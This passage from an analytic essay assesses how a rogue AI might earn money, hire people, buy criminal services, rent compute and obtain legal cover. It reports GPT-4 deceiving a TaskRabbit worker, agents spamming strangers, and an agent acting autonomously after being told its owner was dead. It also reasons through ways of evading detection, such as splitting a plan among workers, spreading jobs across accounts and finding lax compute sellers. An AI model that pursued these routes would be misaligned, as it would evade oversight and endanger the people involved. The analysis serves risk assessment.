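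Andon Labs went further in April 2026 with Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude and manages the stock, prices and work schedule.

After five months, the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had a little over $60,000 of its budget left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Running the AI had cost another $20,000, so the shop's entire revenue would only just have covered that cost. Revenue averaged roughly $130 a day. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports that Luna calculated it would need $500 a day to break even, about four times as much.

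The true loss is probably more than $40,000, because Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs separately. Five months' rent comes to $37,500. If the budget had covered both the rent and the AI, about $2,500 would have been left for all the stock and the wages of two employees.

Luna's prices probably kept some customers away. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally costs $25. The shop had no customers during the visit described in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna also lost track of its own rules. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts only after someone reminded it of the policy it had written.

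Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, and business was brisk in the first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). People buying coffee can see what they are getting and don't have to trust the manager. But two weeks is a short time, and many of the customers may have come because an AI was running the café.

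For comparison, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into about $15,500 on average in a simulated year of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. No agent has shown a return close to this when running a real shop.

### Trading without customers

In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research company Nof1, six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 for a little over two weeks in autumn 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

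| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost nearly $18,000 of their $60,000. In the next season, which ended in December, the two earlier winners' balances fell to about $5,950 each, according to Aigazine. Grok 4.20 won that season, gaining about 12% on average and making money in all four competitions, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. Two weeks of trading in a volatile market is too short to distinguish skill from luck, and these models are now old.

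A 12% gain on $10,000 is $1,200. Running one copy around the clock for two weeks at $2 an hour costs $672, so the AI would make a profit if it could repeat this result. With only $1,000 to invest, the same percentage gain would be $120, far less than the running cost. A rogue AI that starts with little money therefore can't easily support itself by trading, even if it trades well.

### Agents that pay for their own running

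On iLands, a platform for AI agents, each agent has a budget of tokens that shrinks with everything it does. An agent that runs out stays in a state called Deep Rest, with its memory intact, until someone adds more tokens. In the summer of 2026, iLands agents began emailing strangers to ask for paid work.

An agent called Pip, which was about 12 days old, contacted Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who studies AI and ethics. SMARTmania reports that Pip offered portraits, voice recordings and web research, and wrote that its budget would last about two and a half months. Shevlin paid it $50 for a two-page text about what it had done and how it saw itself.

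This was a real sale, but to an unusual customer. Shevlin researches machine minds, and he ordered an agent's description of itself, which he couldn't have bought from a human freelancer. A few other researchers might pay for something similar, but there probably wouldn't be buyers for a thousand such descriptions.

Yun, another agent on the platform, had a more typical result. It told the technology site Futurism that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and that its listing had received no orders in 26 days. Tangermann (2026) points out in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that Futurism could get the articles these agents were selling from ChatGPT for free. Competition from new sellers had already pushed the price he would pay for such work to zero. The agents had human names, and Yun's profile picture appeared to show a child, so some of their emails came close to asking for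 charity.

The agents also hurt their chances by sending so many similar emails. Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University, received about 30 within a few days, according to menow.fr's *À court de tokens, des intelligences artificielles commencent à demander du travail*. Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, denied that the platform had told the agents to send them. After complaints, iLands added a way to unsubscribe and promised to control mass mailings more tightly. The technology site 404 Media covered the emails under the headline *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*.

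In November 2026, an open-source developer who posts as Vechen claimed to have told several models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission to act. According to OhmyNews, Google's Gemini 4 Neon then checked the computer's accounts, opened a cryptocurrency wallet and earned about $5 in 30 hours. Soha's *Chủ nhân giả vờ qua đời, Gemini AI tự mở ví* adds that the money came from two online contests for AI-made work, each with a prize worth about $3. Neon used more than 40 subordinate agents, which worked on entries such as a tiny chess program and a puzzle game. In the same situation, Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of GPT-6.2 refused to carry on by themselves.

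All of this comes from Vechen, who also wrote the software Neon ran on and benefits if it looks impressive. Cryptocurrency payments are public, so others could confirm that the prizes arrived, but not that Neon had no human help. Even if the claim is true, Neon made about 20 cents an hour. One copy costs $2 an hour, or $60 for 30 hours, and Neon was using dozens of copies. It could work at all only because its supposedly dead owner had left a computer with a working email account and an active subscription.

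### Which failures better models would fix

| Problem | Example | Would a better model solve it? | Would a person without legal identity face it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching customers | 2,797 emails, 11 visitors | Partly | Yes, though bot checks are worse for an AI |
| Earning trust | Yun had no orders in 26 days | Only over time | Yes |
| Proving identity | Organizers had to supply bank accounts and sign leases | No | Yes |
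| Staying on task | Muse slept for 40 hours | Mostly | No |
| Judgment | Claudius sold metal cubes below cost | Mostly | No |

The last two problems are the easiest to fix. A roughly human-level AI would by definition keep track of its own policies and check costs before quoting a price. Anthropic blames many of Claudius's mistakes on its training to be helpful, which made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. An AI that cared only about money would be harder to talk into discounts. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has said more ruthless models made larger profits in the company's tests. But Qwen's invoices show that ruthlessness can also end a business within days.

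Better judgment would help somewhat with finding customers. A capable agent would choose a service that people want and contact fewer people, and it might, like Saul, work through someone who already has an audience. Earning trust takes longer, because clients rely on past orders and reviews, which a newcomer doesn't have. Many clients will also assume that an unknown agent is another spammer, however good its work is.

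A more intelligent AI would still lack a passport and the right to sign a lease. The trials hardly tested this barrier because the organizers had already removed it. Bottleneck Labs provided bank accounts, and Andon Labs is the legal employer of Luna's staff. A rogue AI would first have to get such things from someone, so in this respect the trials make earning money look easier than it would be.

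### From single agents to thousands of copies

Zero sales by seven agents is weak evidence about what such agents can do. If each had an independent 20% chance of making a sale in three days, all seven would fail about 21% of the time. Of a thousand copies with the same chance, about 200 would make a sale.

Copies that work together also need only one good idea, because once one copy succeeds, the others can imitate it immediately, until the market is full. An average run in Bottleneck Labs' second trial cost about $450. If each attempt cost that much and one in a hundred led to a profitable business, the copies would spend about $45,000 on average to find the first success. An AI with $600 could pay for only one attempt. Under these assumptions, a lack of money would limit the search long before anything else did, though an AI that ran its own weights cheaply could afford more attempts.

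But copies of one model wouldn't fail independently. If they all prefer cold email, a thousand of them will annoy the same people and trigger the same filters, as the iLands agents did on a smaller scale. Coordinated copies could share a contact list to avoid writing to anyone twice, or deliberately try different kinds of business, but none of these trials tested such coordination. The trials also ended too soon to show whether a patient agent could build a reputation over several years, as many human freelancers do to earn a steady income.

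## Market records on hiring people and criminal services

An AI that can't do something itself can sometimes get a person to do it. When a bot check stopped Saul from advertising in an online forum, Jeffrey Roberts posted the advertisement for free. Other people would do the same job for a fee.

### How payment replaces skill

A buyer has to describe a job, pay for it and check the result, but doesn't need to be able to do the job. Someone who can't drive can order a taxi and check that it stops at the right address. Checking is harder for a job like surgery, because most patients can't judge a surgeon's work.

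A roughly human-level AI could already do most remote work, so it would mainly buy things that require a body or an identity.

| What the AI lacks | What it can buy | How it can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Someone to collect a parcel | Photos or a delivery record |
| A face | Someone to attend a meeting | A recording, or the other side's reaction |
| Local presence | Someone to see whether a shop exists | Photos, if they are genuine |
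| Specialist knowledge | An engineer or accountant | Only as far as it understands the subject |

An AI with an uneven capability profile would need specialists most in the fields where it is least able to check their work.

Poor checking also raises the cost of hiring people. Suppose workers charge $25 for an errand and half of them do it properly. An AI that can't tell good work from bad pays everyone, so each properly done errand costs it $50, compared with $25 if it could refuse to pay for bad work. It also doesn't know which results to rely on.

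### Hiring people openly

Customers already use ordinary gig platforms such as TaskRabbit to hire people to assemble furniture and run errands. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes an early case of an AI using such a platform. In a safety test, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. A researcher operated the TaskRabbit website for the model, so the test is better evidence that GPT-4 could mislead a worker than that it could hire one unaided.

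Human help was cheap. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) cites earlier research that found people solving CAPTCHAs for as little as $1 per thousand. The paper itself studies RentAHuman, a platform that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could search for people by skill, location and price, and book them directly through software. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) credits the platform to the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani.

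One of the first jobs paid $100 for holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it. Another paid $5 for photos of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing", according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. On February 4, a user called Form_young posted screenshots of the sign job and of a $100 payment. ITC.ua (2026) called this the first documented case of an AI paying a person for a physical task, but the evidence was the worker's own screenshots, which can't show whether a person was directing the agent.

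People signed up for RentAHuman much faster than jobs appeared. Within a week of the launch, Futurism reported, people looking for remote work had filled the board where agents were supposed to post jobs. Liteplo's profile on the RentAHuman page of Y Combinator, which backs the company, claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user per month. In December, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

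On February 20, Mehta and Deshkumar counted 303 listings with room for 12,049 workers, because some advertisers wanted hundreds of people to do the same job. The listings had drawn 50,953 applications, but workers had filled only 295 places, or about 170 applications per filled place. More than half of the listings were still open, so the final ratio was probably lower. The median pay was $25 per worker, and over a third of listings offered less than $10.

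The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried to find work on the platform. He first asked for $20 an hour, well below the default of $50, and heard nothing, according to Futurism. He then got no offers at $5 either and began applying for jobs, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He then accepted a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each, but his contact changed the meeting point while he was in a cab, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. After two days he had earned nothing, and every job he had found was advertising for AI startups.

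It is unclear how often the customer is an AI. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 32.7% of listings to software connections rather than the website, but a person can use those too. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from the end of May. Of these, 676 carried the label "human" and only 72 named an agent or bot, but nobody verifies these labels. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that most listings come from people who run or use agents. Artificial Studio (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that an investigation by the newspaper *Die Zeit* found no real hiring by autonomous agents.

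Doubts about who posts these jobs hardly affect whether a rogue AI could use such a market. In February, RentAHuman labeled 300 of the 303 listings "human", including all those posted through software connections, so workers couldn't have picked out an AI that posted a job. The copy in the earlier example, with a margin of $7 an hour, could also pay for about six jobs at the median price with one day's profit.

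An AI would still need a way to pay the people it hires. For JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian lawyer inspected the website's payment page and found that it used ordinary cards and bank transfers. The website also refused him access to jobs because of his country. An AI without an account would need to use someone else's or open one through a company.

### What criminals sell one another

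Crime-as-a-service works like lawful outsourcing. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes small online markets that specialize in bank accounts, stolen card data, malware or access to companies' computers. Other sellers rent out servers and ignore complaints from the police. Europol's *Organised Crime Online* (2025) describes a cycle in which attackers steal data, sell it and use it in further attacks.

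A few suppliers can serve many criminals. In October 2025, police arrested seven Latvians who had rented out phone numbers from about 40,000 SIM cards, so their customers did not have to find the cards or build the equipment themselves. Europol says the customers used the numbers to create more than 49 million online accounts, for purposes ranging from fraud and extortion to migrant smuggling.

Ransomware locks or steals a victim's data to extort a payment. Developers write the program and run the payment site, while customers called affiliates carry out the attacks. US prosecutors who charged the alleged developer of the LockBit ransomware in 2024 said he typically kept 20% of each ransom and left the affiliate 80%. In 2025 Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands, many of which were adding services to attract affiliates.

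The affiliate pays mostly out of the proceeds, so an AI with little money could use skill at breaking into computers in place of starting capital. But the market is limited. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, initially estimated that ransom payments totaled about $814 million in 2024, down from $1.25 billion the year before. With LockBit's split, about $650 million of that would have gone to all affiliates combined.

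Criminals also pay to hide where money came from. The service Cryptomixer mixed different customers' cryptocurrency to make payments hard to trace. It handled more than €1.3 billion in bitcoin between 2016 and November 2025, when police seized its servers and over €25 million. American investigators alleged that an older mixing service, Bitcoin Fog, charged 2% to 2.5%. At the higher rate, hiding $100,000 costs $2,500, which would hardly hold back an AI that earned well. But mixing only makes the money harder to trace. Spending it through a bank still requires an account in somebody's name, and customers can lose whatever they deposited if the service disappears or the police seize it.

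### Violence arranged through recruiters

Some groups sell violence in a similar way. *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* (Riehle, 2025) describes the typical attacker as a young person who is recruited online, instructed from a distance and paid for threats, assaults or killings. ASIS International's *Violence as a Service Recruits Young People* explains the roles that Europol distinguishes. An instigator orders and finances the attack, usually from outside the target's country, and a recruiter finds someone to carry it out. The instigator needn't know the attacker or be able to fight.

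*Internasjonal innsats mot voldsoppdrag på nett* (2025), by the Norwegian police (Politiet), says the networks deliberately choose young attackers to lower their own risk. Swedish law doesn't allow children under 15 to be prosecuted, which makes them especially useful to gangs.

Eleven European countries now investigate these networks together in a taskforce called GRIMM. In its first year it made 280 arrests and identified more than 1,400 people with links to the trade, according to Blackburn (2026), in *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests*. Fudzilla breaks down the 193 arrests of the first six months:

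| Role | Arrests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 84 | 44% |
| Perpetrators | 63 | 33% |
| Enablers, who help run the service | 40 | 21% |
| Instigators | 6 | 3% |

The low number of instigators suggests that distance protects the person who pays, though the number may also be low because one instigator can order many attacks. The police stopped all 63 perpetrators before they could act, so buyers often got nothing for their money. Arrest records can't show how many other attacks succeeded.

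Instigators already work remotely, so an AI could in principle take their place. It would depend on inexperienced teenagers and on recruiters, who were the largest group of those arrested. These networks commit individual crimes, and paying for a single attack differs from buying the organized force needed to hold territory.

### Cheats, informants and unreliable workers

Buyers in criminal markets can't sue a seller who takes their money and delivers nothing. A seller has a reason to deliver only if doing so costs less than the future profit it would lose by cheating. Suppose cheating would damage a seller's reputation and lose it $4,000 in future profit. The seller will fill an order that costs $500 to deliver, but it gains by cheating on one that costs $5,000. An AI would therefore be more likely to be cheated if it saved up for one large order than if it made small purchases.

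When police close markets, sellers expect less future business under the same name, so cheating becomes more attractive. Europol reports that criminal markets now close sooner on average and that mistrust among users is widespread. In June 2025, police closed Archetyp Market, which had more than 600,000 users and had handled at least €250 million in drug sales. Two other large markets shut down soon afterwards, possibly so that their administrators could leave with customers' money. According to Europol, this kind of theft, called an exit scam, is endemic. A new market, BlackOps, opened in July and had nearly 64,000 listings by the end of November. Buyers can therefore replace a closed market quickly, but they have no reason to trust the new one.

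Some markets hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers, an arrangement called escrow. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime described a large example, Huione Guarantee, in a 2025 report on organized crime in Southeast Asia. Money launderers and other sellers used it to deal with strangers. Escrow protects the buyer from the seller, but both have to trust whoever runs the market.

The police may also be running the market. In 2017, Dutch officers secretly ran the drug market Hansa for about a month and collected information on its users. An AI can't always tell a genuine seller from an officer, and paying more doesn't help, since an officer will accept the higher price too.

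Lawful workers are unreliable in more ordinary ways. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* mentions a $40 job collecting a parcel in San Francisco that attracted 30 applicants and was still undone two days later. Buyers can be unreliable too. Of the 37 listings that RentAHuman marked as completed in February, 35 showed no worker hired. One of the two researchers did a small job there to test the process, submitted proof, and never received a reply or any money. Workers who have gone unpaid may demand payment in advance from anonymous buyers, and the AI would then risk paying for work that is never done.

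Buyers on RentAHuman check physical work mainly by asking for evidence. YeckehZaare found that 37.1% of the 779 listings required a photo, 26.6% a video and 30.9% proof of the worker's identity, but only 10.7% required proof of location. Image generators make photos easier to fake. An AI can send a second worker to inspect the first one's work, but this roughly doubles the cost, and the second worker may not go to the site either.

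An AI buyer faces these limits differently from a human one:

| Limit | For an AI buyer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | Milder | Nobody can jail it, though police can seize its servers and money and arrest its helpers |
| Informants | Somewhat milder | A worker can't describe a face, but can hand over messages and payment details |
| Cheating | Worse | It can't confront a seller in person and has to pay someone else to do so |
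| Entry to closed markets | Worse at first | It has no old acquaintances to vouch for it |
| Checking physical work | Worse | It depends on cameras, records and other workers |
| Managing many sellers | Milder | Its copies can answer every message and test sellers with small orders |

Prison deters people partly because they have only one life. An AI with copies elsewhere might accept a high chance of losing one server, so it could take risks in these markets that a careful criminal would refuse. Its helpers could still go to prison, so they would want more money or refuse. The barrier to entry may also weaken with time. Europol describes forums as places where members build trust and vet newcomers online. A patient AI could earn a reputation there as a person does, though it would have to start again when the forum closed.

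### Splitting a job so that nobody sees its purpose

A buyer can keep a plan from the people it hires by giving each of them a small part. JURIST's contributor imagines an agent that learns a person's daily routine by asking several strangers to note one ordinary fact each, and only the agent combines the answers. Real workers on RentAHuman do accept jobs without knowing what they are for. Pérez Colomé found a listing in Porto that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Somebody did the job, although the listing gave no reason for it.

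Splitting a plan among workers works best when the parts are cheap, look harmless and don't depend on one another. If a plan needs 20 errands and each worker has a 95% chance of doing the job properly, all 20 succeed only about 36% of the time. The AI can make up for unreliable workers by spending more. Hiring two people for every errand raises the chance that all 20 get done to about 95%, and at $25 per person it costs $1,000 instead of $500.

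Hiring more workers also means more people who might talk. If each has a 1% chance of reporting something odd, the chance of at least one report rises from 18% with 20 workers to 33% with 40. A single report about a harmless errand may lead nowhere, but the platform can see every listing from the same account and connect errands that look unrelated to the people doing them. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on the February listings. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 as suspicious, with one false alarm, though the researchers had written them after reading the same listings. An AI with many accounts could spread its jobs across them, but it would have few other platforms to use. YeckehZaare searched two competitors in May and found one listing on the first and none on the second.

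Secrecy is harder to keep when the work needs skill. An engineer who designs one part of a machine has to know what the part connects to and what load it must bear, and will often guess the rest. During the Second World War, most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know what they were making. But the scientists who designed the process did, and the US government relied on vetting, guards and wartime loyalty to keep them quiet. A roughly human-level AI could do much of the design itself and hire people only for simple steps. This approach fails where the physical work also takes expertise, as in a laboratory, because the person at the bench has to notice when something goes wrong and understand why.

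### What any payer can hire

An anonymous buyer with a working means of payment can hire people for errands, photographs, public appearances and routine online work. At RentAHuman's median price, $10,000 could pay for 400 jobs. A buyer willing to break the law can also buy stolen data, malware, phone numbers, servers and help hiding money, though some of these purchases will turn out to be scams or police operations. Such a buyer can also order violence, but there is a considerable risk that the attack never happens.

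These markets don't supply strangers who understand the whole plan, keep it secret for years and refuse better offers. Criminal groups get something close to this from family ties, long acquaintance and the threat of revenge, and companies get it from careers, contracts and courts. Money helps maintain such relationships, but creating them with money takes time. These records therefore contain nothing like the earlier example, in which $50,000 secured a trustworthy helper. A higher salary might attract better candidates, but it would also attract people who intend to take the money and go to the police.

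If a plan needs even one person to hold property or negotiate with officials while knowing they work for an AI, having millions of dollars instead of thousands might not help the AI carry it out.

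## Legal and supplier records on buying compute and legal cover

Hired helpers are of little use to an AI that has lost its servers or bank account. A rogue AI needs compute the whole time it runs, and it needs legal cover for almost everything it owns. Companies and people who sell compute or legal cover have more reason than a gig worker to ask who is paying.

### The rental market in 2026

The best-known sellers of compute are the big cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Newer companies called neoclouds rent out almost nothing but AI chips. Verdict's *Neoclouds* lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale and Crusoe among the main ones and puts their rates between a half and a seventh of what the big companies charge. A new customer can choose among many sellers, but those sellers depend on very few suppliers, above all Nvidia. CoreWeave, for example, made 76% of its 2024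 purchases from three suppliers.

GPU rents rose during 2026. In October, Nebius raised its hourly price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50, and for the newer B300 from $7.85 to $9.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Market prices are lower. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* cites data from the company Silicon Data showing that the H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. Sources disagree about the newer B200. Silicon Data reports that it rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, while the data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* show its rent more than doubling since January.

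An H100 can run about 2.4 of Karnofsky's copies, so at Nebius's price each copy costs $1.88 an hour, close to the $2 in the earlier examples. But a large model doesn't fit on one chip. In a 2024 online debate about rogue AIs, one participant roughly estimated that a model with 10 terabytes of weights would need 20 servers with eight H100s each and could produce about 15,000 tokens a second.

At $4.50 per chip per hour, those servers cost $720 an hour, or about $526,000 a month. If an hour of skilled work takes between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, as it did for GPT-5, the AI could do 54 to 540 hours of work every hour, at a cost of $1.33 to $13 each. But it pays the $720 whether or not it has any orders, so if it charges $30 for an hour of work, it has to sell 24 hours of work every hour to cover the rent. An AI of this size can't start with the $1,460 that covered a month's rent in the earlier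 example, so a lack of starting money would hold it back much longer.

The AI might also have trouble finding available chips. Ko's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박* reports that Nebius's chief revenue officer expects to sell all the capacity his company will open in 2027. He has an interest in making compute sound scarce, but TrendForce, an independent research firm, expects a shortage of memory chips, which AI servers also need, to last through 2027, according to The New Indian Express's *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. Large companies can secure supplies with long-term contracts, while smaller buyers may have to pay more. During a shortage, a supplier also loses little by turning away a doubtful customer, because somebody else will take the chips.

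### What sellers have to know about their customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), providers would also have to report certain foreign customers who train large AI models. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Even if enacted, the reporting duty would not cover an escaped AI that already has its weights and only needs to run them.

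A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, deals with a different problem, Chinese companies renting chips they aren't allowed to buy. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a license requirement for advanced chips in data centers that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units on the Commerce Department's scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 H100s. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data center has such customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

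This obliges sellers to find out which country a customer belongs to, but not whether a person is behind the order. The rule also may not last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the authority for all of it, since Congress has not passed the law the department wanted. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that another bill, from June 2026, would allow but not require cloud providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

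Suppliers can also set their own conditions. In November 2026, Nvidia told data center operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. It is unclear how well this works, but a similar Nvidia requirement for identity checks would apply to most neoclouds at once.

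Researchers have proposed that cloud providers identify their customers much as banks do. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews these proposals and notes that checks are harder when customers send huge numbers of small requests, often from software, than when a few large companies book long training runs. It also cites the objection that such checks wouldn't reach capable open-weight models running on hardware outside the big clouds. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that critics consider identity checks incompatible with privacy rules. Providers could watch for unusual patterns of use instead, but misuse might not stand out. The 160 chips in the example would cost $6.3 million a year, about 0.2% of the revenue that Nebius expects for 2026.

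### The dispute over paying for compute

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) started the debate that produced the 160-chip estimate. Segerie was worried about AIs that copy themselves, pay for their own servers and adapt to avoid shutdown. He argued that if a chip costs $1 an hour and an AI can reliably earn that much, the number of copies can grow exponentially. He expected the growth to level off eventually, but thought people might never get rid of such an AI completely.

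One critic thought rogue AIs of roughly human ability would struggle, because they would live at the edges of society, have to fight off constant attempts to shut them down, and have far less compute than the AI companies they need to keep up with. Once they spent large sums, they would also have to deceive the police and everyone they dealt with. The critic expected crime by AIs to be hard to stop, but thought stopping them from paying for compute would be relatively easy. Running more copies would get more work done but also make the AIs easier to detect.

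Another participant doubted that anyone could cut off the supply of compute, because owners all over the world have chips that nobody tracks, many sellers ask few questions, and some countries might keep lax rules to attract business. Governments have also found it very hard to eliminate hacker networks and insurgent groups. Someone else in the discussion said they had rented 24 H100s the week before without any identity check. According to Longterm Wiki, the AI-testing nonprofit METR later concluded that no decisive barrier would keep rogue AIs from multiplying on a large scale.

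However, the participant who doubted a cutoff didn't claim that rogue AIs could get even 5% of the world's chips. He thought people could shut them out of most of the supply, increasingly so over time, and he didn't think survival alone would make them a takeover risk. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether people could eliminate a rogue population than about how large it could become.

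Whether access or money is the binding constraint depends on how much the AI earns. At $4.50 an hour, an H100 costs $39,420 a year. The world had about 20 million chips of this kind in May 2026, so one can work out what it would cost to rent every chip that remained within an AI's reach:

| Share of the world's chips within reach | Number of chips | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000,000 | $39 billion |
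| 1% | 200,000 | $7.9 billion |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | $790 million |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | $79 million |

An AI that can spend less than the amount in the last column runs out of money before it runs out of chips to buy. An AI that can spend more is limited by access, so extra money buys it no more compute. In the earlier example of gig work, profit peaked at 56,000 copies, which need about 23,000 chips. Access would limit that AI more than demand for its work only if sellers kept it from using about 99.9% of the world's chips. Most owners use their chips themselves or have promised them to large customers, so this is less difficult than it sounds.

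Partial enforcement also helps by raising the AI's costs. If a seller closes the account halfway through a prepaid month and keeps the money, each hour of compute has cost the AI twice the listed price, so a copy listed at $1.88 an hour costs $3.76. If the critic is right and almost every seller can recognize and refuse a rogue AI, a single willing supplier is more useful to it than another million dollars, because without one it would depend on compute that it can take without paying.

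### Who owns an AI's property

Even a willing supplier usually needs a customer who can sign a contract. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* describes AI systems as the property of the companies that create them, and contracts between people and AIs as unenforceable at best under current law. A rogue AI therefore needs a person or a company to own its servers and hold its money.

Registering a company costs no more than a few hundred dollars in most US states. Paying someone to own it on the AI's behalf would cost more, because that person would be the legal owner and the AI couldn't sue to get its property back. If the AI paid the owner $100,000 a year and the owner expected the job to last ten years, the owner would gain nothing by stealing the company's assets while they were worth less than $1 million. Once they were worth $5 million, the owner would gain about $4 million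 by stealing them. The AI would therefore have to pay the owner more to stay loyal as the company's assets grew.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern thought that software might not need a human owner. His paper *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) is about the limited liability company (LLC), a type of American company that can own property, make contracts and sue. An LLC's founders can write most of its internal rules. Bayern argued that these rules could bind the company to follow a program's decisions, and that the company could continue to exist without any human members. The program would then control a legal person without being one itself.

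In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, described companies without human controllers as a threat. He predicted that they would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over human-controlled companies. A company would also give a program an identity it could use to trade and build up wealth. LoPucki didn't expect bans to work well, because governments often don't know who controls the companies they register and companies can move to another jurisdiction.

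Others think Bayern misread the law. The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that existing business law doesn't let AI systems gain the powers of a legal person this way. Under the model LLC statute, which many US states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Part of the dispute is whether founders can override this rule.

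Even if Bayern were right, an AI would have trouble opening a bank account for a company without people. Banks generally have to find out who controls a company before they open an account for it, and this company would have nobody to name. A company with a human owner could get an account more easily, but the AI would have to trust the owner not to take the company's property.

### Laws against AI personhood

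Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognizing AI personhood in 2024. These laws changed little in practice, since AI systems had no such status before. They also don't directly address Bayern's argument, in which the legal person is the company. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by forbidding AI systems to own property or serve as company directors or managers.

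In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make people liable if they knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would also cover developers who fail to take reasonable precautions, and that Hawley wants the law to treat agents as products. The bill would increase the legal risk of knowingly running a rogue AI.

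### Giving AIs the right to trade

Salib and Goldstein instead propose that AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. They argue that this would make people safer. Under current law, a company has a strong incentive to switch off or reprogram an AI that only partly shares the company's goals, and the AI has a strong incentive to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

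The invented numbers below show how this works. In each pair, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | Humans keep the peace | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| AI attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If humans don't attack, the AI gets 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If humans attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. It therefore attacks in both cases, and humans reason the same way, so each side ends up with 1 instead of the 3 it would get if neither attacked.

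Suppose peaceful trade is worth another 4 to each side. Mutual peace is then worth 7 to each, and an AI that expects peace no longer gains by attacking. But an AI that expects an attack still does better by fighting. With these numbers, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side has to believe that the other wants peace too.

Salib and Goldstein don't think a single grand peace treaty would work, since after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. They rely on many small deals that courts can enforce, such as an AI providing a cancer cure in return for computing power. They also reject granting AIs only a right not to be shut down, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable.

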